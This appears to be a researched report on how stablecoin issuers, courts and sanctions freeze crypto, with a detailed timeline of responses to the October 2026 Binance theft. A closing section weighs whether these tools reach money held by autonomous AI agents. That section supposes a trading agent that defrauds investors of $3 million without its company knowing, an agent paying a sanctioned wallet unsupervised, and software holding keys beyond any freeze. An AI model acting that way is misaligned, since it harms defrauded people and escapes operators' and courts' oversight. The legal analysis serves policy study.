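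When an address is blacklisted, the holder keeps the key and can still see the tokens but cannot send them. The address can still receive USDT, according to *CeFi vs. DeFi* (2021), a comparison of conventional and blockchain-based finance. Tether can also destroy, or "burn," the tokens at the address and issue the same number of new ones to the police. The blacklist applies only to the issuer's own token. Any bitcoin or ether in the same wallet stays usable, as Daodu (2026) points out in *Tether and Circle Froze $2.3 Billion in Hours After the Binance Hack*.

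### Police requests, court orders and the issuer's own judgment

Tether's terms let it freeze tokens when the law requires it or when Tether "deems it prudent", according to *Stablecoin Issuer Freeze Risk and Treasury Security Management Whitepaper* (2026), a guide for businesses by the blockchain security company BlockSec. "Prudent" isn't a standard of proof, so a holder who thinks the evidence for a freeze was too weak has nothing in the terms to measure it against.

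Many freezes start when a victim complains to the police, who then contact Tether. Since December 2023 the company has also had a policy of freezing wallets on OFAC's sanctions list. It sometimes freezes wallets based on its own analysis of the blockchain, without a police request, according to *Can Frozen USDT Be Challenged*, a guide by the law firm EMM Legal.

Circle's *When Open Systems Are Tested* (2026) describes a narrower policy, in which the company freezes USDC only when an appropriate authority legally compels it to. But CryptoSlate's *Circle’s USDC freeze powers face fresh scrutiny after blocked wallets* reports that Circle's written policy also lets it block an address if it decides, "in its sole discretion", that failing to act would threaten the security or integrity of its network. Otherwise it needs a valid legal order from a recognised American or French authority.

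### How much the issuers have frozen

Tether said in April 2026 that it had helped freeze more than $4.4 billion, almost half of it in connection with American authorities. It later told ICIJ, an international network of investigative journalists, that the figure was about $4.7 billion. On 29 October it froze about $1.57 billion more after the Binance theft, which would bring the total to roughly $6.3 billion.

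Circle has frozen much less. A blockchain researcher counted at least 119 million USDC that Circle had frozen before the Binance theft. Circle then froze over $800 million in one day.

Tether's use of the blacklist has grown quickly. *CeFi vs. DeFi* counted 449 Ethereum addresses that Tether had blacklisted by 2021, compared with 8 for Circle. BlockSec counted 962 wallets, containing $228 million, that Tether froze in the 30 days to 8 April 2026. Of these, 127 were on Ethereum and the rest were on another blockchain, Tron.

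Tether rarely reverses a freeze. Of the $1.26 billion it froze in 2025, it had burned 55.6% and released 3.6%, according to BlockSec figures reported by Forkast. The figures don't show whether the release rate is low because Tether makes few mistakes or because innocent holders struggle to get them corrected.

### Tokens that leave before the freeze

An issuer can lock a wallet within minutes, but a thief can empty it first because that takes only seconds. In *Tether Freeze Gap Becomes Laundering Loophole for Criminals*, the crypto compliance company AMLBot measured the time between Tether starting a freeze and the freeze taking effect, which was 44 minutes in one case. Holders moved more than $78 million in USDT on Ethereum and Tron during such gaps.

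That sum is small compared with the billions Tether has frozen, but it excludes tokens that owners moved while police were still preparing a request or Tether was considering it. In *Ordering Power is Sanctioning Power*, Wu, Bai and colleagues (2026) found that at least 7.3% of the USDT addresses and 18.7% of the USDC addresses they studied were already empty when the freeze took effect. Some of the owners may have moved their tokens before anyone contacted the issuer.

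### The Iranian central bank's wallets

On 23 April 2026 Tether (2026) announced that it had frozen $344 million in USDT at two addresses. It said that several US authorities had given it information about "activity tied to unlawful conduct". The announcement did not name the owner or mention a court order. In January Tether had frozen $182 million in wallets linked to Venezuela's state oil company, its largest freeze until then.

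The two wallets were linked to Iran's central bank, which was already under American sanctions. Enzer, Fletcher and colleagues (2026) explain in *So Your AI Agent Sent Stablecoin to an Iranian Wallet* that OFAC added the wallets' addresses to the bank's entry on its sanctions list only after the freeze.

If OFAC had listed the addresses before Tether froze them, whoever held the keys could have read the announcement and moved the money.

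OFAC's unpublished orders to banks have a similar effect, but Tether could freeze the $344 million without holding the keys or an account for the owner.

### Circle and the Drift theft

On 1 April 2026, hackers stole more than $270 million from Drift, a crypto trading platform. They were probably working for North Korea, according to Fortune (2026). The hackers had approached Drift's staff at a conference in late 2025, posing as a trading firm, and gradually gained access to its systems. After the theft, they converted many kinds of cryptocurrency into USDC and moved it off the Solana blockchain, where Drift operates.

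Circle could have frozen the USDC in the meantime but did not. Drift's investors sued Circle two weeks after the theft. Their lawyers argue that the company had "technical and contractual authority" to act, according to The Block's *Circle hit with class action lawsuit over alleged inaction* (2026).

Circle answered its critics in *When Open Systems Are Tested*, arguing that requiring legal compulsion for a freeze also protects every USDC holder from arbitrary or politically motivated freezes. It admitted that the law was too slow for thefts like this one, and asked for a "safe harbor", or legal protection for issuers that act quickly against illicit activity. Banks already have similar protection when they comply with American sanctions.

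Circle's argument is strongest when it has only a social media post or a victim's word to go on, and weaker when police have traced the tokens and want them frozen for a few days while they go to a judge. Gizmodo reports that Jeremy Allaire, Circle's chief executive, has said the company can freeze a wallet "at the direction of law enforcement or the courts". But prosecutors in New York complained to US senators in January 2026 that Circle had refused police requests that came without a court order. Scott Simons, a detective in Milwaukee County, told ICIJ that he had seen more than a dozen cases in which Circle either declined to act or received the order too late.

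### A warrant that Circle said it could not carry out

A court order can stop stolen tokens from moving without returning them to the victim. Around May 2025, a Wisconsin man received a text from someone calling herself Lenora. She persuaded him that they were in a relationship, then had him convert savings into USDC and deposit it on a fake investment platform. In August, a county court ordered Circle to freeze about 381,000 stolen USDC in a private wallet, and Circle immediately complied.

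In December a judge told Circle to invalidate those tokens and issue the same number to the sheriff. Circle replied that it was unable to do this, and prosecutors charged it with a misdemeanour for disobeying the warrant. Circle called the charge meritless and argued that the Wisconsin court had no jurisdiction over it.

Tether can do what the warrant called for, and says it has reissued $1.1 billion of illicitly obtained tokens. Joshua Cooper-Duckett, who traces stolen crypto for a living, told ICIJ that Circle could simply update its code to do the same. In a footnote to its court filing, Circle said it had generally agreed with federal prosecutors on another method, in which it would permanently freeze certain tokens and compensate victims with new ones.

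The New York prosecutors suspect a financial motive. Circle invests the dollars that back its tokens and keeps the interest, so it continues to earn money from a frozen token that nobody can redeem. Tether also earns interest on the assets behind frozen tokens, whereas when an American bank blocks money under sanctions, the interest goes into the blocked account.

### What the GENIUS Act will require

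The GENIUS Act of 2025, a federal law that regulates stablecoins meant for payments, will soon make it harder for an issuer to claim that it lacks the technology to freeze tokens. The Act lets a company issue these stablecoins only if it can and will obey any "lawful order." Such an order can require the company to "seize, freeze, burn, or prevent the transfer" of its tokens.

The Act's definition, quoted in the law firm guide *Seizure of Frozen Crypto Wallets on Circle*, requires a court or an authorised federal agency to issue the order under federal law. The order must identify the tokens or accounts with "reasonable particularity", but it doesn't have to name the owner. It must also be open to review or appeal.

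This would not settle every dispute like the one in Wisconsin, because a warrant issued under state law may fall outside the definition. An informal request from a detective doesn't appear to meet it either. The definition covers only "final and valid" orders. Under the Treasury's proposed rules a seizure warrant would count, according to Orrick's *FinCEN and OFAC Propose Rule for Payment Stablecoin Issuers* (2026), although the word "final" might seem to exclude an emergency order that a judge grants without notice.

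FinCEN and OFAC (2026) published those proposals on 10 April and took comments until 9 June. Issuers would need the technology to block, freeze and reject transactions that break federal or state law. According to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2026), the duty would extend to tokens held by people with no direct relationship with the issuer. An issuer would have to act only if someone could identify the token or wallet with reasonable particularity, according to WilmerHale's *Treasury Announces Proposed Rule to Implement the GENIUS Act’s Requirements* (2026). It would not have to work out from a suspect's name which addresses were theirs.

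The Act takes effect on 18 January 2027, so it does not yet bind issuers in December 2026. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued its main rule in October 2026. That rule takes effect on the same day as the Act and covers matters such as the reserves behind each token. *OCC Issues Final Rule Implementing GENIUS Act Stablecoin Framework* (2026) reports that the OCC left sanctions and money laundering to a separate rule, which it will write with the Treasury.

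FinCEN and OFAC's rule would take effect 12 months after they issue the final version, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. Even if they issued it in December 2026, its detailed requirements would take effect nearly a year after the Act does.

### Holders who sue Tether

In April 2025, Tether froze $44.7 million without a court order in eight wallets that Riverstone Consultancy, a Houston company, controlled for a client. Riverstone alleges in a New York lawsuit that Tether acted at the request of a local police department in Bulgaria, and that the police should have used the formal procedures for freezing assets abroad. Riverstone asked Tether for an explanation, and Tether referred it to the Bulgarian police, who did not reply, according to DL News' *Tether froze $44m in crypto for the Bulgarian police*.

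The police may still have been right about the money. ZachXBT, a pseudonymous crypto crime investigator, traced it back through several transfers to investment scams. But Riverstone could not answer that accusation before the freeze, and afterwards neither Tether nor the police would discuss it.

Two Thai businessmen have a stronger complaint about timing. On 30 October 2025, Tether froze about $42.4 million of USDT at ten Ethereum addresses in two and a half minutes. The seizure warrant cited in their lawsuit is dated 19 February 2026, 112 days after the freeze, according to The Defiant's *Tether Froze $42.4 Million Three Months Before A Seizure Warrant, Lawsuit Says*.

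The men want the court to rule that the freeze had no legal basis, stop Tether from burning the tokens, and make it hand over the interest. They have also asked a court in North Carolina to return the property. As of 2 September 2026, neither court had ruled on who owned the tokens or whether Tether was liable, according to COIN360.

### What an innocent holder can do

Tether's defenders argue that a stablecoin issuer should not wait for a judge while stolen money disappears. Austin Campbell, who teaches at Columbia Business School, says that businesses that transmit money have a "100% obligation to freeze" assets they suspect are involved in crime. The $1.1 billion in tokens that Tether has reissued also supports acting quickly, since police could not have recovered much of that money if the thieves had already spent it.

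This justifies a quick freeze, but not one that lasts for months without a judge's approval. Tether could freeze tokens at once and release them if the police did not get a court order within a fixed time. Two weeks would match the American limit on restraining orders issued without notice, though foreign police might need longer.

For now, a holder can ask Tether or the police to reconsider, or sue, though suing makes little sense if only $5,000 is frozen. A holder can also contest a forfeiture case, but prosecutors may not bring one until long after the freeze.

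American constitutional rights may not help either, because they generally limit the government, not private companies. Officials who persuade Tether to freeze a charity's tokens might therefore not need the warrant that the KindHearts ruling required, unless a court decides that Tether was acting as the government's agent.

Requiring a court order before a freeze doesn't protect every innocent holder. In March 2026 Circle froze 16 business wallets because of a civil lawsuit. One belonged to a bridge, a service that lets people use tokens from one blockchain on another. The bridge served thousands of users with no connection to the lawsuit, according to AMLBot's *Circle Froze 16 Business Hot Wallets*.

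## The Binance theft of October 2026, timed tool by tool

On Thursday 29 October 2026, hackers emptied the internet-connected wallets of Binance, the world's biggest crypto exchange. TRM Labs, a blockchain-analysis company, reports in *North Korea Steals USD 6.36 Billion From Binance* (2026) that they took about $6.36 billion across ten blockchains, and calls it the largest crypto theft on record. Over the next month, stablecoin issuers, the FBI, American prosecutors and a court in Abu Dhabi all acted against the same stolen money, which allows a direct comparison of how fast their tools worked.

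*Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (Dvornik, 2026) gives most of the times for the first night, citing TRM. *Inside the hour that froze $2.3 billion* (Chowdhary, 2026) gives the times of the first alert and of Binance's public statement, converted from New York time. The middle column measures time from the main sweep, when most of the money reached the thieves' wallet.

| Time (UTC) or date | After the main sweep | Event |
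|---|---|---|
| 29 October, 20:05 | | Thieves start emptying Binance's wallets |
| 20:24 | 0 | Main sweep |
| 20:38 | 14 minutes | A security researcher alerts Tether |
| 21:01 | 37 minutes | Tether freezes 971.1 million USDT |
| 21:04 | 40 minutes | Circle freezes 823 million USDC |
| 21:15 | 51 minutes | Binance acknowledges a "potential security issue" |
| 22:01 | 1 hour 37 minutes | Ripple freezes 40.5 million of its dollar token, RLUSD |
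| 22:10 | 1 hour 46 minutes | World Liberty Financial freezes 27.8 million of its dollar token, USD1 |
| 30 October, 00:08 | 3 hours 44 minutes | Arbitrum's Security Council moves about $30 million out of the thieves' wallet |
| 31 October to 1 November | 2 to 3 days | The FBI and Secret Service blame North Korean hackers |
| 12 November | 14 days | American authorities announce that they have seized or restrained $1.2 billion |
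| 18 November | 20 days | News of the Abu Dhabi freezing injunction, for up to $6.5 billion |
| 23 November | 25 days | American prosecutors announce a forfeiture action over $1.1 billion |
| 1 December | 33 days | Date set for the next Abu Dhabi hearing |

### The first four hours

Tether made its first freeze 56 minutes after the theft began. Taylor Monahan, a researcher at the security collective SEAL, became suspicious and contacted Tether 33 minutes in, and Tether froze the main wallet 23 minutes later. It then kept adding addresses to its blacklist. By about 21:25 its chief executive, Paolo Ardoino, had announced freezes of more than $1.5 billion, and by 00:30 TRM had counted about 1.77 billion USDT frozen.

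Tether and Circle both acted before Binance told the public that anything was wrong, and two days before the FBI named a suspect. They only needed to know which addresses held the stolen tokens.

Circle's speed is surprising, because it had not frozen any of the USDC that the Drift hackers handled in April. This time it said it had acted "in coordination with law enforcement", which need not mean that it had a court order. It would be remarkable if anyone had obtained one in the 26 minutes after Monahan's alert. The Secret Service says its investigators helped to freeze stolen funds within minutes of the hack. Circle may have relied on a direct request from officials, or on the clause in its policy that lets it block an address to protect its network.

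Smaller issuers took about an hour longer, and the thieves had already sold 48 million RLUSD by the time Ripple froze the other 40.5 million. The lending platform Aave froze the markets the thieves had used, and the exchange Coinbase blocked transactions involving the compromised wallets.

Arbitrum, a network that runs on top of Ethereum, had no blacklist, but its 12-member Security Council can change the network's software in an emergency if nine members sign. The council temporarily replaced the part of the software that passes transactions into Arbitrum, then sent two transactions from the thieves' address without its key, according to Basis Desk's *Tether, Circle, and Arbitrum Council Freeze 44% of $6.43B Stolen from Binance* (2026). The transactions moved 8,426 ether and 74.6 million of Arbitrum's own token, ARB, to a holding address.

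If police had done this, FATF would call it a seizure, because control of the tokens changed hands. But the council is a private committee, and no judge had to approve its decision. It had used the same power in April against the hackers of another crypto company, KelpDAO. Similar interventions may be possible elsewhere, since the tracking site L2BEAT found that 79 of 83 such networks can change their software without giving users time to withdraw first.

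Binance also stopped its own customers from depositing or withdrawing money until the morning of 1 November. Some had borrowed to bet on crypto prices, and they lost their positions because they couldn't deposit the extra collateral they needed as the market moved. Binance promised to replace stolen assets, but for more than two days its customers, whom nobody had accused of anything, had less use of their money than the thieves had of the stolen bitcoin.

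### What share of each token was frozen

TRM's figures from the first night give a rough share for each kind of token.

| Token | Frozen or moved by 00:30 UTC on 30 October | Known to be out of reach | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| USDT | About 1.77 billion | About 685 million | About 72% |
| USDC | About 825 million | No figure | Unknown |
| RLUSD | 40.5 million | 48 million | 46% |
| Ether | 8,426 | More than 420,000 | About 2% |
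| Bitcoin | None | 18,270 | 0% |
| XRP | None | 233.46 million | 0% |
| SOL | None | 970,500 | 0% |

The USDT share is an estimate. It counts only the tokens that Dvornik reports the thieves had sold or placed on lending platforms as out of reach, and there may have been others. The thieves moved part of the money into tokens without an issuer, so some value appears under both USDT and ether. All the ether that anyone stopped was on Arbitrum rather than Ethereum's main network.

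The $2.7 billion that TRM counted as frozen was 42% of the stolen money. The thieves held another 38%, about $2.4 billion, in ether and bitcoin. About 20% was in other tokens, including XRP. Ripple is closely associated with XRP but could not freeze it, because only Ripple's dollar token has a blacklist.

In February 2025 hackers took about $1.5 billion from Bybit, a Dubai-based exchange. The FBI blamed the same North Korean group, TraderTraitor, within a week. Almost everything stolen was ether, and only about $43 million, or 3%, was frozen. Dvornik concludes that the response to the Binance theft was no better and that the thieves had simply taken more tokens with issuers.

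The share of ether and bitcoin frozen was as low in 2026 as at Bybit, which supports that explanation. The mix of tokens limited how much anyone could freeze, but the amount of stablecoins frozen also depended on how fast the issuers acted. The thieves got hundreds of millions of USDT out of reach on the first night, and if Tether had waited two weeks for the American seizure orders, there might have been little left to freeze.

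### Why the totals differ

Estimates of the amount stolen vary only slightly. Binance puts it at $6.34 billion, TRM at $6.36 billion, Chainalysis' *The $6.4 Billion Binance Exploit* (2026) at about $6.4 billion, and the blockchain-analysis firm Elliptic at $6.43 billion. The companies probably valued the tokens at slightly different prices.

The totals for frozen money differ more, mainly because people counted at different times. Tether's and Circle's announcements added up to more than $2.3 billion by 21:25 on the first evening. Binance counted $2.54 billion at 23:35, TRM $2.7 billion an hour later and Chainalysis about $2.8 billion on 30 October. Binance then said about $3 billion, but gave $2.85 billion for frozen or intercepted assets in its security report of 3 November. Elliptic's estimate of 44%, reported on 5 November, equals roughly $2.83 billion.

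The US Department of Justice's *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency* (2026), published on 23 November, gives the largest recent official figure, more than $2.9 billion. This covers cryptocurrency that the United States helped to freeze, seize "and/or" return, so it doesn't show how much Binance has received. Binance had not confirmed an amount by 22 November, according to Radar Digital's *Binance hack* (2026), and Elliptic still found $2.35 billion in wallets linked to the attack.

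The amount frozen therefore rose by about $2.7 billion on the first night and perhaps $0.2 billion over the next three and a half weeks. The second figure is very uncertain because the counts use different definitions, but the court orders in November can't have added much.

### The FBI's list and the role of sanctions

The FBI and the Secret Service blamed TraderTraitor for the theft in messages the weekend after it happened (Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft*). TRM and Chainalysis had each reached the same conclusion from the blockchain. North Korea's mission to the United Nations denied any involvement.

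The FBI published a list of the thieves' addresses and urged exchanges and other crypto businesses to block transactions linked to them. The request was not a court order. Several platforms replied that they were decentralised and could not stop anyone's transactions.

The list also went out of date quickly. Elliptic counted about 12,000 wallets and 40,000 transactions in the first few days, with the money moving to a new wallet every 25 seconds. At that rate, the thieves would use more than 3,400 new wallets in a day. A wallet that was clean when an exchange checked it in the morning could hold stolen money by the afternoon.

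Tom Robinson, a co-founder of Elliptic, said the laundering ran "on autopilot", but he thought it was probably ordinary automation supervised by humans, not an AI agent. The hackers had used Binance's internal AI tool during the theft while taking control of two engineers' access, but the company's investigation did not establish that an AI model had planned or carried out the theft on its own.

OFAC had published its North Korea designations the day before the theft, but it doesn't appear to have added the thieves' addresses to its list since. On 7 November the State Department called on other governments to enforce their existing sanctions, according to The Korea Times' *US calls for coordinated action against N. Korean cyber threats* (2026). South Korea was still considering new sanctions.

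If the FBI is right about the thieves, a new listing might change little in law. American officials associate TraderTraitor with the Lazarus Group, whose property American companies must already freeze. Listing the addresses would mainly add them to banks' and exchanges' screening software. The FBI's list already does this in part, but it lacks the legal force of a designation.

### What the court orders added

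American authorities announced on 12 November that they had seized or restrained more than $1.2 billion of the stolen crypto. Issuers had probably frozen most of it already, since the overall total hardly changed that month. On 23 November, prosecutors announced their forfeiture action over more than $1.1 billion of these assets. The sum could be smaller because token prices fell or because prosecutors left some assets out.

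That was fast for a forfeiture case; prosecutors waited about seven months after seizing Malofeyev's money before they sued. But Binance still has to claim the tokens as an innocent owner, or wait for the government to win them and pass them on. The Justice Department has said it wants to help Binance recover them.

Binance applied separately for freezing orders in the courts of Abu Dhabi Global Market, a financial zone that applies English common law and where the exchange has its global headquarters. The orders, which the judge may have made earlier, became public on 18 November. By then Binance had absorbed the loss, according to *Binance Abu Dhabi mega-injunction ‘one of largest freezing orders ever made’* (Nagraj, 2026), so any money recovered should go to the exchange and not its customers.

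*Binance secures order to freeze stolen $6.5bn crypto* (Malinga, 2026) reports that Justice William Stone granted a worldwide freezing injunction for up to $6.5 billion against the unidentified hackers. He also made orders protecting the stolen assets themselves. Some require unidentified people to hand the assets over, while others apply to named businesses that hold stolen tokens but are not accused of wrongdoing.

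The orders against the named businesses are more likely to have practical effect than the worldwide injunction, because nobody knows the hackers' names or what else they own. The orders require 18 companies, including Circle and World Liberty Financial, to keep the tokens frozen and not to lend, swap or mix them with other assets, according to Hayes (2026), in *Abu Dhabi court*. An issuer can normally reverse its own freeze whenever it likes, but a company that does so in breach of these orders risks punishment for contempt if the court has power over it. Circle might dispute that power, as it did with the court in Wisconsin, but it has said it is working with Binance and the authorities.

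The orders should also help Binance get tokens back, because some issuers and exchanges had told it they wanted a court order before releasing any. A company that returns tokens to the wrong person may have to pay the rightful owner. If the judge orders the transfer, the company can cite that order when responding to later complaints.

Binance's lawyers will also circulate a "living list" of addresses that hold stolen assets. The list had 26,000 entries by mid-November. An exchange that receives tokens from a listed address will find it hard to argue that it did not know about the injunction. Constant updates deal with the main weakness of a fixed list, but each new entry depends on tracing that no opponent has yet challenged in court. An innocent customer who receives a payment from a listed wallet could have that money frozen.

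Tether froze the most but is not among the 18 companies. It plans to work directly with Binance on reissuing the tokens, in consultation with the authorities. That may return the money sooner than a lawsuit would, and Binance's claim to it looks strong. But Tether could then destroy and replace well over a billion dollars of tokens without a judge in Abu Dhabi deciding who owns them.

The recoveries can't simply be added together, because a token that Tether froze may also be among the assets that American prosecutors want to forfeit. Hayes warns that the published totals may overlap. If they do, the American court may have to decide who receives tokens that an issuer has already offered to replace.

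Stone was due to decide on 1 December whether to continue the orders over the stolen assets, and on what terms. The outcome doesn't seem to have been reported by 5 December.

### Notices to Bitcoin wallets

The Abu Dhabi orders let Binance serve court papers through a blockchain. Binance sent notices in English, Korean and Chinese to Bitcoin wallets, according to The Unhashed's *Binance’s Bitcoin Court Orders Test Legal Enforcement* (2026). The wallets held about 21,543 bitcoins, 85% of them in 19 wallets. The Unhashed valued the bitcoins at $1.6 billion, though at the price on 2 December they were worth closer to $1.3 billion.

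The notices do not freeze the coins, because whoever has the key can still send them. Bitcoin has no issuer that could blacklist the address, and no council with emergency powers like those of Arbitrum's council.

A notice may still help Binance later to argue that the key holders know about the case, which it will need to do to get a final judgment against them. It also leaves a public warning beside the coins for any exchange that receives them. But the thieves can keep or spend the bitcoin if they never use an exchange that obeys the order.

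Money launderers, rather than the hackers, may be reading the notices. Michael Barnhart, who researches state-backed hacking at the security company DTEX, told Greig that TraderTraitor usually passes stolen funds to Chinese launderers almost at once, in return for a lump sum or a percentage. This may be why Binance included a Chinese version. The wallets held about 3,300 more bitcoins than the thieves took from Binance. Some of the extra bitcoins were probably bought with other stolen tokens, but some could belong to people who had nothing to do with the theft.

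### An unusually visible theft

This theft was unusually easy to spot. Billions of dollars left the world's biggest exchange within minutes, in transfers recorded on public ledgers, and an outside researcher noticed before the exchange said anything. By contrast, Stephen Wilden spent eight weeks sending bitcoin to a fraudster before he realised anything was wrong.

Binance also cooperated fully and had the resources to do so. About 100 people joined its response, it had direct contact with the FBI and the Secret Service, and it hired a large international law firm. It knew the first addresses because its own wallets had sent the money there, which gave investigators a starting point for tracing the rest. Nobody else claimed the tokens. Tether would have a much harder decision if two companies claimed the same wallet and neither had a police report.

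The timetable probably makes the courts look slower than they are. Once the issuers had frozen the stablecoins, lawyers and prosecutors had less reason to seek a court order for them quickly. The Heinz and Craig Wright freezes each took about two days, and a court might have acted as quickly here if the issuers had not already frozen the tokens. But even two days would have been far too slow for the RLUSD, because the thieves sold more than half of it in the first two hours.

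## Whether these tools reach an AI system with no legal identity

After the Binance theft, Tether and Circle froze more than $2 billion before anyone had named a suspect. They could have done the same if an AI system had held the key, because an issuer needs only an address to freeze funds. Most court freezing orders assume that a human or an organisation controls the money, so a court usually needs more than an address.

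If a bank, exchange or issuer can refuse to move an AI system's money, existing tools can probably freeze it, at least for a while. None of these tools can stop a bitcoin transfer when software holds the only key. There seems to be no reported case of a court freezing assets after finding that an AI system controlled them with no human behind it, so lawyers have to reason from older cases.

### Personhood laws in 2026

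No AI system is a legal person anywhere, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a paper on legal controls for autonomous systems. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested giving some robots the status of "electronic persons". *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) notes that the EU has since dropped both that idea and a proposed directive on AI liability.

Some American states have gone further and ruled out personhood for AI systems. Legislators in twelve states have introduced bills since 2022 that deny AI systems personhood, consciousness or both, according to *Can AI be conscious in Ohio?*, an essay that criticises the bills as premature. Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have passed theirs. SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight* reports that the Idaho and Utah laws stop any government body from recognising an AI system as a legal person. Oklahoma's House of Representatives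 approved a similar bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026).

A Missouri bill would bar AI systems from owning property or holding corporate roles, according to Fox News' *Ohio lawmaker proposes comprehensive ban on marrying AI systems*. A Kentucky legislator has proposed that nobody should be able to use AI to avoid criminal liability (James (2026), in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*).

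These laws do not stop the police from seizing an AI system's money, because a forfeiture case is against the money itself. But in those states they rule out making the AI system itself a defendant, which would be one possible solution.

### What AI agents with wallets can do

An AI agent is software that pursues a goal through many steps without a person approving each one. Companies already provide wallets for agents. Enzer and colleagues explain that once a user sets the limits, the agent can hold, spend and trade stablecoins by itself. The crypto exchange Coinbase has developed x402, a payment protocol for agents, and Google has one called the Universal Commerce Protocol.

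Agents have also started to run small businesses. Since April 2026 an agent called Luna has managed Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, as an experiment. It chooses the stock, sets the prices and hires the staff (Quinn, 2026, *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*). A court could freeze the shop's takings by sending an order to the business behind the shop and to that business's bank, without mentioning Luna.

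Agents' crypto wallets are harder to freeze, and how much harder depends on who can approve a payment. Some wallet companies hold the key for the agent or have to co-sign each transfer. A court can treat such a company much like any other custodian, because it can refuse to sign. If only the software has the key, no company can block a transfer by refusing to sign it.

As early as 2014, Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, pointed out in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* that bitcoin lets software do business on its own account, without a bank or any financial tie to a human or company.

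### When an agent pays a sanctioned wallet

Suppose a Texas company's AI purchasing agent sends 5,000 USDT to one of the Iranian central bank's listed wallets, and no employee chose the recipient or saw the payment. The tokens would still arrive despite Tether's freeze on the wallet.

OFAC could fine the Texas company even though nobody there intended the payment. It is legally unclear whether the software acted for the company, because a leading definition of agency requires the agent to consent to act on someone's behalf, and software may not be able to consent. A model American statute on electronic transactions avoids the problem by defining an "electronic agent" as a program that acts without human review.

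Enzer and colleagues expect officials to spend little time on this puzzle and to ask three practical questions instead:

- **Control:** Who funded the wallet, set the agent's permissions, controlled the signing of payments or could have blocked this one?
- **Knowledge:** Who had, or could have had, screening results or other warnings about the recipient?
- **Benefit:** Who gained from the payment or from using the agent?

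Under these tests, the company that deployed the agent is the most likely to be liable. A wallet provider could also be liable if it held the key or signed the payment without adequate screening, and so could an issuer that had the power to freeze the tokens. Developers are at less risk if nobody can alter or control their code.

A company that sends its agent to deal with high-risk counterparties and deliberately avoids screening them could face criminal charges on a theory of "willful blindness". When OFAC decides whether to pursue a civil case, it considers what controls the company had and whether the company itself reported the payment. The lawyers therefore recommend that companies program agents to stop and ask a human when something looks suspicious.

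This approach works well for the Texas company, which has a name, an office and a bank account. But a fine would not bring back the 5,000 USDT, and the three questions do not help if nobody can find out who funded and set up the agent.

### Who owns money held by software

Money in an AI system's wallet usually belongs to a person or company. If a shop gives an agent $10,000 to buy inventory, the money still belongs to the shop. If the agent instead gets money by deceiving someone, the victim may have a claim to it.

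Ownership is less clear if the agent earned the money and nobody can trace the person who set it up. In *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, Fagan (2026) imagines an automated newsletter that keeps selling subscriptions after every record of its owner has disappeared. Agents can also create other agents, and the economist Tyler Cowen has suggested that nobody owns an agent created without a human's instruction.

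Fagan thinks existing property law can supply an owner for an AI system. He would apply accession, the rule that a cow's owner also owns its calf, if investigators could trace the system to someone or if it ran on a server that only one person or company used. If it ran on a large cloud provider's machines and nobody could trace its owner, he would give ownership to the first person to get decrypted access and take custody of it. If the system was not worth the trouble of capturing, the government or a charity could offer a bounty.

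Fagan was mainly worried that ownerless software would avoid tax. His rule of first possession works less well for money that may be stolen, because a stranger could take the wallet before the victims had found a lawyer. A freeze prevents this by keeping the money in place until a judge decides who owns it. No court seems to have applied either of Fagan's rules to an AI system's earnings.

Older rules also cover property without an owner. In England, a dissolved company's remaining property passes to the Crown, and American states take custody of long-abandoned bank accounts. These rules give the state a legal claim, but it still needs a bank or someone else who controls the money to hand it over.

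The *Van Loon* ruling doesn't exempt bitcoin in an AI agent's wallet from the law. The ruling concerned code that nobody could own, and the bitcoin can have an owner even if nobody knows who it is.

### How the tools compare

| Tool | What it assumes | Best answer for an AI target | Have courts accepted it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil forfeiture | A crime connected with the property | Sue the property and prove a human's crime | Yes if the culprit is unknown, but apparently not if an AI system acted alone |
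| Sanctions designation | A person or organisation, and a foreign interest in the property | Designate the operator, the developer or a foreign company | Yes for people and companies, but not for software that nobody can own |
| Freezing injunction | A defendant who can be sued | Sue the unknown operators or the custodian | Yes, but apparently not where no human was involved |
| Regulator's freeze through a court | A wrongdoer, and a firm that holds the money | Sue the account holder as a relief defendant | Yes, but apparently not for an account run by an AI system |
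| Issuer's freeze | An address | None needed | No ruling found on tokens held by an AI system |

### Forfeiture when no human committed a crime

Civil forfeiture depends less on the owner than any other tool that needs a court, but the government still has to prove a crime. If a human used the AI system to commit fraud, the case is much like any other, even if prosecutors never learn the human's name.

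Suppose instead that a company tells its trading agent to make as much money as it lawfully can. The agent collects $3 million by selling fake investments, and no employee knows. Fraud normally requires an intent to deceive, and criminal statutes apply to people and organisations. Prosecutors could argue that an employee ignored obvious warnings or kept the money after learning the truth. If no employee did either, prosecutors may have no crime to prove. A money laundering charge would not help, because it also depends on an earlier crime.

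The case against the *Palmyra* rested on attacks by its human crew, which Congress had made a ground for forfeiture, even though Justice Story described the ship itself as "the offender." Congress could pass another law that let courts forfeit money an AI system had obtained by deception, regardless of what any human intended.

The Delaware General Assembly's draft law on AI-run companies, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), shows one way to write such a rule. It would presume that an AI agent intended its acts and any consequences an ordinarily careful person could have foreseen. Applied to the trading agent, that presumption would cover both the fake investments and the victims' losses. But the draft concerns one kind of company formed under state law and would not change federal criminal law.

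A temporary freeze is much easier to get. A judge needs only probable cause, and victims' complaints and a trail of payments would normally suggest a human fraudster. The possibility that no human was responsible might not come up until trial.

Even then, a judge might never hear an argument about whether software can commit a crime. An AI system can't own the money, so it can't file a claim to it. A human operator could file one, but would have to swear to an interest in the property and might then face questions about the fraud. If nobody filed a claim, the government could win by default.

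### Sanctions without a known person

An AI system does not fit the usual definition of an "entity" in sanctions rules. OFAC could instead designate the humans who run the system, or a foreign company that holds its money. If several people managed the system together, OFAC might treat them as an association, though the court in *Van Loon* did not decide whether it can.

The president could also sign a new executive order aimed at dangerous AI systems and define "entity" in it to include software. The order would be quick to issue, but IEEPA would still require a foreign interest in the property, which officials might be unable to show if nobody knew who controlled the system. Since *Van Loon*, officials also can't count on a court to accept the order's definition. No president appears to have issued such an order, so no court has ruled on one.

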